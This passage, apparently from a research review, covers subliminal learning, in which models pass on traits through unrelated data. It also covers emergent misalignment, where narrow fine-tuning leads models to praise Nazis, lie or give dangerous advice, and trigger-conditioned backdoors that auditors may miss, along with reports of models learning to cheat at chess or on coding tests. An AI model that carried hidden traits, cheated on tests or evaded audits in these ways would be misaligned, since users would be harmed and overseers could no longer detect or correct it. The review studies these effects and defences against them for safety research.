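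They tried two remedies. The first trained a probe on both easy labels and unsupervised consistency, hoping that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. The second combined up to 256 probes, in case some tracked truth when the most obvious one did not. Some combinations avoided the political feature, but combining probes did not solve the same problem with the online comments. No technique did reliably well on the three challenges.

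These tests favoured the unsupervised probes in one way, because the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true". But they did not test ICM itself, fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, some of which may cope better. Canavan and colleagues could see the failures only because they had the correct labels. Someone using such a method to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no labels to check it against, and might not find out that it had failed until the damage was done.

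## Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that have no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. The training signals discussed in earlier sections, however poor, all concerned the task on which researchers tested the model.

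### Owls from lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, teacher and student were copies of the same model. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) saying that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. In a replication with a small Gemma model, reported in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), the owl-loving teacher continued the list 817, 53, 29, 751, 372 with, for example, 43, 19, 582, 291, 857.

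The student trained on thousands of such answers without seeing the system prompt. Cloud and colleagues then asked it questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word". *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. When Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned, it passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

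Several controls help show what the lists contained. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher did not acquire the preference, so the lists didn't encode it in a way that any model could learn. Hadley and Gultepe mention two more of the original controls. A model could not identify the animal when hundreds or thousands of the examples were put in its prompt instead of being used to train it, and shuffling the numbers within the answers eliminated the effect. Cloud and colleagues also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait, to rule out the possibility that training on any numbers would produce the effect.

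The results varied a lot between models and animals. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but found it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes, as Nief, Fu and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, where neither language nor pretraining could be the cause. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network had 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with a training loss that ignored the three extra outputs.

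The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher. It learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on pictures of random noise. It still classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

This is possible because all 13 outputs use the same hidden layers. Learning to recognise digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, which also changed its three extra outputs. The student could match those outputs by changing its own hidden layers in a similar way. Its ten digit outputs still had their random starting weights, but these were close to the weights the teacher's hidden layers had adapted to, so the student's new hidden layers worked with them too.

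### Why a small step doesn't lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that generalises this argument. Let θ₀ be the parameters that the teacher and student both start from, and let Δ_T be a small change to the teacher's parameters. Let f(θ, x) be the model's outputs for an input x, and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters at θ₀. Because Δ_T is small, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ_T.

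The student tries to match the teacher by minimising the squared loss

L(θ) = ½ ‖f(θ, x) − f(θ₀ + Δ_T, x)‖²

At θ₀, the gradient of this loss is Jᵀ(f(θ₀, x) − f(θ₀ + Δ_T, x)), or about −JᵀJΔ_T. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes the student's parameters by

Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJΔ_T

The inner product of the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η (JᵀJΔ_T) · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student never moves away from the teacher. The derivation holds for any input x, including pictures of noise and requests for numbers.

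For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its output on some unrelated input is 3a − b. Learning its own task changed the teacher's parameters by (0.1, 0.2), which raises this output by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.1 × (3, −1) = (0.03, −0.01). This step moves b in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, but the inner product of the step and the teacher's change is positive, at 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001.

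If the teacher was changed by a gradient step on some loss, such as the error in classifying digits, then a gradient step that trains the student to imitate the teacher on a different task also lowers that loss for the student or leaves it unchanged, to first order.

The proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters. A student that starts elsewhere has a different matrix of derivatives, J′, so the inner product of Δ_T with the part of the student's step that comes from the teacher's change is η (J′Δ_T) · (JΔ_T), which can be negative. The proof also assumes a single small step of ordinary gradient descent. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately, can break the guarantee. The proof depends less on squared loss, because matching the teacher's full probabilities with cross-entropy gives a weighted version of the same squared length.

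Even when the assumptions hold, the inner product may be zero or tiny, and a step towards the teacher's parameters may not pass on any particular behaviour. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem is local. A larger change in the teacher at first gives the student a clearer signal, but it can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers over many steps.

Kitkana and Arora tested what happens after the first step. In 78% of steps, the student's update had a positive component along the direction that improves digit classification. The average cosine between the update and that direction was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. When they removed this component from every update, the student matched the three extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. Nearly all of its learning about digits therefore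 came from this small component, sustained over many steps.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment. A teacher with a system prompt has the same parameters as the student, so Δ_T is zero. Something else must explain how the prompt's effect ends up in the student's parameters.

### From numbers to owls

A prompt about owls must change which numbers the teacher writes, or the student would have nothing to learn. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that this happens through token entanglement. A language model computes scores for its whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, from an internal state with only a few thousand dimensions, so it can't raise the score of one token without affecting others. In their example, making "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable, and a prompt about 087 can make the model favour owls. A student that learned to write 087 more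 often might then favour owls too.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found this kind of leakage when a teacher passed on a favourite digit. The preference leaked only through output vectors that overlapped with those of neighbouring tokens. But Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that animal preferences still transferred after they excluded entangled tokens from the training data, so entanglement isn't necessary. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) reports that researchers use "entanglement" for at least four kinds of link between an animal and a number, and that evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

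Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, the few positions at which teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher might write 7 where a cat-loving teacher would write 4. Leaving these positions out of the training loss removed most of the transfer. This shows where the signal is, but not how training on these tokens makes a student prefer owls.

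Part of the signal can be how often the teacher uses each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in a list with a random draw that matched only those frequencies. The new lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. In the OLMo models, most of the signal must have been in how numbers depended on the prompt or on one another.

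*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of how the student acquires the trait. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations, and found that fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour.

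The same vector affects everything the model writes. It makes the model name the teacher's favourite when asked about animals, and it causes arbitrary quirks specific to that model when the task is to write numbers. Filtering removes the meaningful effects but leaves the quirks. The student learns the vector because doing so helps it reproduce the quirks, and it acquires the preference as a side effect. This also suggests why the theorem's reasoning may extend to prompted teachers, since adding a fixed vector to a layer is equivalent to changing a bias parameter there.

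This account predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students usually acquired a stronger preference for an animal when the steering vector for it worked better on the untrained model. Neither steering nor training had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is arbitrary. It would not be if, for example, a cat-loving model wrote more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations passed on the trait, adding random noise to the model's weights should weaken the effect. When the researchers used a noisy copy of a model as both teacher and student, the change in preference instead became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. They describe the result as evidence, not proof, of arbitrary structure. The noise might also have made the models easier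 to change by fine-tuning.

Hadley and Gultepe's other results conflict with the steering-vector account. When a steering vector had created the teacher's bias, the student learned that vector at the layer where they had applied it. When a system prompt had created the bias, students still acquired the preference, but training a single steering vector on the same data did not produce it. The disagreement may arise because Blank and colleagues ran their main experiments on other models, and because Hadley and Gultepe trained the vector at only one layer. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues found that steering no longer predicted transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference. Steering vectors probably explain much of the transfer in some models, but not all of it.

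The student also usually needs tens of thousands of examples to find the right vector. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats finding the vector as a noisy inverse problem, the task of inferring a cause from imprecise effects. Some changes to the activations hardly affect the numbers in the lists, so small sampling errors can lead to large errors in the recovered vector.

### Whether the effect comes from low-rank fine-tuning

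Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α controls the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, but it can work only along eight directions at a time.

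Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They suggest that the student could learn only which digits are common, but that at some ranks it instead finds a solution that ties the digits to the preference. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of seven or eight billion parameters. Even with LoRA, they found no transfer when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

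Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, though plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. The digit classifier didn't use LoRA either, so transfer doesn't require low-rank training in general. Low-rank training does seem to make transfer much easier in larger chat models, unless full fine-tuning failed there because of unsuitable learning rates. Pythia-160M is weak evidence of what full fine-tuning does in larger models, because it is tiny, has no chat training, and its teachers acquired their preferences by fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so we can't tell whether Cloud and colleagues' strongest results depended on LoRA.

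Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect is fragile is more convincing. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. When they tested the student with the same prompt, up to 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the prompt, the figure was about 13%. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. An auditor who tested the model with a different system prompt might therefore miss the trait.

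### Paraphrases, related traits and images

Gisler and colleagues used ordinary prose instead of numbers. Their teachers were GPT-4.1 nano models with a preference for a particular animal, and they had to paraphrase sentences on other subjects faithfully. A second model checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The gain for eagles was 11.1 points. The gains for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the gain for owls wasn't statistically significant.

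In another experiment, the teachers paraphrased insults to their favourite animal. The students still came to prefer that animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. The same insults paraphrased by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins were not enough to produce the preference.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, found that traits transferred through lists of names, minerals, chemical elements, colours and musical instruments, and through common-sense reasoning and news summaries. The strength of the transfer was hard to predict. A love of whales transferred through the summaries at close to 100%, but a love of giraffes did not transfer through them at all.

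The student may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in log-probability. A teacher that liked emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, compared with about 97% if the gains were random. The answers that gained tended to belong to the same group as the teacher's trait, such as similar colours or animals.

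*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) found that a topic often transfers from teacher to student better than the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. However, when the teacher hated owls or the colour crimson, its students rarely named them as favourites. A rise in "cat" answers is therefore evidence that cats have become more prominent in the model, but not always that the model has acquired the teacher's preference.

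Amjith and colleagues also used the students, which had trained only on numbers, to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a student that favoured cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than before. Students with a favourite colour or art style changed the pictures by less than one percentage point. The researchers explain that a small shift spread over the whole prompt can change which animal appears, whereas a colour depends mainly on a single word, such as "dress".

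### Skills, triggers and cheating

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether more complex traits transfer between copies of the same Qwen model.

| Trait | Training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3% (untrained model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting a random network's outputs (variance explained) | Word lists and ordinary answers | 0.27 (best linear formula) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
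| Answering in French after a female name | Numbers | 0.0% (after a male name) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheating at chess | Numbers | 10.9% (untrained model) | 58.3% | Nearly always |

Letter counting could be a case of elicitation, since the untrained model could already do it some of the time. But the researchers created the random network themselves, so the student can't have learned its outputs in pretraining. The filter also removed all digits from the training data, so the student's score is evidence that a new ability, though weak, can pass through unrelated text.

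This result depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry much more information than the text alone. When the student trained only on the teacher's text, it learned the answer format, but its answers explained none of the variance. The chess and main French results also used these probabilities. The French trigger did transfer through text alone, but with a training set 50 times larger.

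Steering vectors don't fully account for these skills. The best vector that Dubiński and colleagues found raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, but it failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data. The student was still right 11.1% of the time on those higher counts.

### Students with a different starting point

When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from the letter-counting Qwen teacher, it scored 9.5% on letter counting, about the same as a control student (9.3%). Direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%, so the model was able to learn it. The lack of transfer fits the original finding that teacher and student need the same base model.

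Tang and colleagues found exceptions to the rule. They used families of small models that differ in only one respect, such as the random starting parameters or the order of the pretraining data. They trained students with many settings and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
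|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The counts were far above chance, so traits can pass between models that don't share a starting point. But a shared starting point makes a large difference, and the medians leave out the students that showed no clear gain. The theorem guarantees a non-negative effect only when the models share a starting point, though it doesn't rule out a positive effect in other cases. Models that learn from similar text may come to link some animals and numbers in similar ways.

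### Detection and prevention

In all of these experiments, the trait was still passed on after the researchers removed references to it from the data. Hadley and Gultepe looked for the trait in a model's activations as it processed the data and found no sign of it. The gradients, however, pointed towards the teacher's steering vector, but only when the teacher was steered rather than prompted, and detecting this required knowing which vectors to look for.

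Examining the trained student works better. Amjith and colleagues' weight lens measures how strongly the LoRA correction pushes activations towards the model's representation of each candidate word. Among 12,688 English words, the teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students with an animal or colour trait, and in the top ten for all 30. For cat students, the first word was "kitten". The method also separated these students almost perfectly from students without a trait. So far it has worked for concepts with a name, and it may not find a trait such as a tendency to cheat at chess.

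An auditor could also examine the data before training. SALVE, a method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), searches for a prompt that would explain why a teacher produced the data, and often recovers a description of the trait. It also worked on pairs of preferred and rejected replies chosen to carry a trait. Such pairs can affect students from other model families.

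Several defences limit how the student changes during training. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) restricted how far the student could move along a direction associated with the trait. This cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. Liminal training keeps the student close to the original model early on and gradually relaxes the constraint. It worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. The student learned more slowly at first and then caught up.

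*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) lists other options, such as paraphrasing the prompts, mixing data from several teachers, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait during training so that the student doesn't need to internalise it. How well inoculation prompting works can depend on how precisely the prompt names the trait, which is a problem if nobody knows what the trait is.

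Egan and colleagues designed a method called STIFLE for unknown traits. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks. The task-specific part of the parameter change differs between datasets, while the trait's part should be nearly the same in all of them. If Δ̄ is the average change and S the covariance of the changes, the estimated direction of the trait is

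û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

In effect, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. A skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 4 gets a weight of 1.25, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 100.

In tests with ten tasks, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine and applied it to the tenth. Removing enough of the student's change along this direction eliminated the animal preference without harming performance on the task. Pushing the student much further along the direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which reveals the trait. The method finds the most consistent part of the teacher's influence, which could also be a harmless habit of style. They tested it only on animal preferences in one Qwen model, and it might miss a trait that appears only after a trigger.

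### In what sense the data were unrelated

The number lists were unrelated to owls in meaning, but they were statistically related to the teacher's preference for owls, because a teacher with a different preference would have written slightly different numbers. A coin-flip reward, by contrast, carries no information about which answer is correct.

Small differences of this kind add up over many examples. Suppose an owl-loving teacher writes a certain number 1.2% of the time and an ordinary one writes it 1.0% of the time. A single list of ten numbers would be almost no evidence of which teacher wrote it. But for someone who knew both frequencies, a typical set of 10,000 such lists from the owl-loving teacher would favour that teacher as the source by more than 100 million to one.

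A person reading the lists doesn't know how a preference for owls would change the number frequencies, and an unrelated model doesn't contain that information either. Even a student that started as a copy of the teacher can't identify the animal when the lists are in its prompt. But its parameters contain the same arbitrary links between owls and numbers as the teacher's, so changes that make the teacher's numbers more probable also tend to make owls more probable. The lists therefore contain information about the preference that mainly models closely related to the teacher can use, and only when trained on the lists.

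## Narrow training data and the broad behaviour learned from it

Training data with nothing hidden in it can also have wide effects, because the model may learn a much broader rule than the developer intended.

Suppose every training example is a request for a Python program, answered with a program that has a security hole. The rule "write flawed code here" fits these examples, and so does "behave badly everywhere", since writing flawed code is one way of behaving badly. Both rules give the same training loss because all the examples are about code. They lead to different behaviour only outside coding, for example when a user says "I'm bored". As with the two rules for forming English questions, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

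### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on coding requests whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned, and 65% were when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected this result, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

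The original study had two controls. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers were the same insecure programs as in the main experiment, but the users asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment, and the second shows that the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because it gave the assistant an innocent reason to write the code.

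*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Later datasets produced it even in models with half a billion parameters. Training on data other than code can also cause it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtle mistakes caused slightly more than obvious ones. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found the effect after training models to stop refusing requests on a narrow subject such as cybersecurity.

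Language models wrote most of these datasets, so the hidden signals behind subliminal learning might have contributed to the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by fine-tuning models on chemistry answers people had written on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Part of the effect may therefore be a general loss of safety training, which fine-tuning on good answers can also cause.

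### Harmless examples with wide effects

Training on harmless examples can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on individually harmless facts. In one experiment, as described by Dubiński and colleagues, the training data mixed 90 answers to personal questions that each matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model learned to identify as Hitler and became broadly misaligned, but only when a prompt used the same unusual answer format as the 90 examples.

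OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains a harmless case in a real product, in which the company's models from GPT-5.1 onwards kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training.

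The behaviour remained mostly in the context where OpenAI had rewarded it, and a weaker version appeared everywhere else. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other modes.

### Facts that no single document contains

A model can also combine many examples into a fact that no single example contains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and hidden cities given names like "City 50337". A single distance leaves a circle of possible locations, but several circles usually meet at one point. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't simply copy a nearby city's location.

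After about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a typical local food, although it had never trained on such questions. Models trained only on the outcomes of coin flips could determine whether a coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of numbers could define the function that connected them and compute its inverse.

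When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on the cities and coins. The comparison favours fine-tuning, which used far more examples, and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing. But going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference, so the model probably inferred the facts during training, not at test time by recalling examples. The method was unreliable, and the model never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where both were tested.

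Treutlein and colleagues asked whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting every document that states it. Their results suggest that the model may still be able to infer it from scattered hints. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related inference, in which a model uses facts stated in its earlier training to interpret later examples.

If the model already has a concept of Paris, linking City 50337 to it improves thousands of distance predictions at once. Shifting towards an existing concept of a malicious assistant likewise makes thousands of insecure programs more probable. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) suggests that both effects depend on the concepts the model already has. The same insecure-code training made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect switched direction repeatedly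 as pretraining went on.

### Why the broad rule can win

A small calculation shows how a broad change can be the easier one. Suppose training changes the log-odds of a bad answer by

b + c·x

where x is 1 for coding prompts and 0 for all others. The number b is a general tendency and c is specific to code. If the training data require an increase of 4 on coding prompts, b = 0 and c = 4 would do, and so would b = 4 and c = 0. But on coding prompts the gradient is the same for both numbers, so gradient descent from zero raises them equally and ends at b = c = 2. If bad answers started at 1%, they rise to about 35% on coding prompts and 7% on everything else.

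This is also the smallest change that fits the data. Its size is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, compared with 4 for either extreme. If pretraining has made the general tendency twice as prominent as the specific one, meaning that a change in b has twice the effect on the log-odds, the general tendency accounts for four-fifths of the increase.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team concluded that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. The post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently had the lower training loss.

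Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for one that made bad behaviour spread less to other subjects. None gave clearly better behaviour on those subjects at a similar training loss. This is limited evidence, because they varied only the schedule. Every run used the same data, so none penalised bad behaviour outside finance.

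Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between learning a behaviour and spreading it. They fine-tuned five models on subjects such as unsafe medical advice and measured the share of unsafe answers on that subject, p, and on another one, q. With Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, the results fell close to a line:

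Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

With a slope β of 0.5, for example, a rise from 50% to 84% in unsafe medical answers might accompany a rise from 16% to 31% in unsafe answers about home repairs. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so these changes reduced the spread of unsafe answers to other topics only by weakening what the model learned from its training data. The line was less reliable at predicting models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe answers.

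Training only the last three layers lowered the slope. For medical advice and home repairs it was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three were trained. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user too much, spread almost completely whichever layers were trained.

A behaviour also spreads more to situations that resemble the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the original model's activations on a test prompt and its average activations on the training prompts. Fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, which makes the correlation look stronger than it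 would be for single prompts. But the same calculation gave only −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning, so the pattern comes mainly from the fine-tuning.

Even the format of the data matters. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as conversational advice and as code completions, the change of format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They argue that the model therefore doesn't simply switch to an evil persona, because prompting for one produced no such dependence on distance.

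The system prompt used in training also affects how broadly a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, with 15 different system prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Learning tended to be narrower when the training prompt moved the model's activations further from their usual state, with correlations of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

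They also tested whether closeness to the usual state causes the spread. They first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would without one, then taught it a new behaviour under that prompt. The narrowness of sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points and that of cheating from 18.5 to about zero, while goblin mentions stayed fairly narrow (61.9 to 51.3). This supports a causal link, but the strength of the link depends on the behaviour.

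### When the behaviour stays narrow

Adding ordinary data can remove most of the visible effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models trained half on ordinary conversations and half on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Only one became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. In the calculation above, good answers to ordinary prompts keep b near zero, so the whole increase must come from c.

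But the remaining misalignment is narrow only in when it appears. Dubiński and colleagues tested models with ordinary questions and then with cues from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

| Model and training data | Ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only (original study) | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
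| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |

With the cue, the models gave the same wide range of harmful answers as before, not just bad code. The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The cue can be ordinary. A model trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

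The amount of chat data in the mix made surprisingly little difference to the rate with a cue, but chat training after the insecure code worked much better. The calculation suggests this may be because the first stage raises both b and c, and the second then removes the part that depends on b. When the two kinds of data are mixed, c has to grow to the full amount.

The last row also changes how to interpret the original control. A legitimate request prevented misalignment on the standard questions, but GPT-4.1 still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned teaching materials. GPT-4o gave almost none (0.3%). A low score on ordinary questions therefore doesn't rule out conditional misalignment, including in the six models trained with chat data.

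*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but cast doubt on claims about it, mainly those about how suddenly it comes and goes. The researchers trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples were enough to restore good behaviour, which survived another round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared.

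### Whether truthfulness spreads

Honesty might spread as readily as bad behaviour does. A model trained to answer easy questions truthfully might also be truthful when nobody can check its answers. Experiments from 2023 tested this with 69 pairs of training and test data, and the 15 hardest pairs became a benchmark called GENIES.

Researchers trained LLaMA models to judge which of two replies better followed an instruction. Their main measure was elicitation, the share of examples a model judged correctly out of those it was able to judge correctly. The models transferred well across large changes in subject, language or difficulty, and the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 85% elicitation. Its average elicitation fell to 53%, about the same as guessing, on tests designed to expose particular wrong rules, such as preferring replies that repeat common misconceptions or flatter the user.

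The models' choices agreed more with how likely a reply was as internet text than with whether it followed the instruction. The models had therefore not learned to judge whether a reply followed the instruction, though choosing the likelier text gives the right answer in most ordinary cases. Methods that used the models' internal activations helped only a little, and the best scored 8% higher than ordinary fine-tuning. These models are now old, but in 2026 the stress test by Canavan and colleagues found a similar problem, in which political leaning or toxicity replaced the concept the researchers wanted.

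These experiments are consistent with those on emergent misalignment. In both, the model learned whichever broad tendency the training made easiest to strengthen. Explaining the purpose of the training may help, since *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that a behaviour generalises better when the model also trains on the reason for it.

### Inoculation prompting

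Developers can also limit unwanted generalisation by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, then removing it after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who named this technique in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the trained model answered in English without the instruction but still often used capitals.

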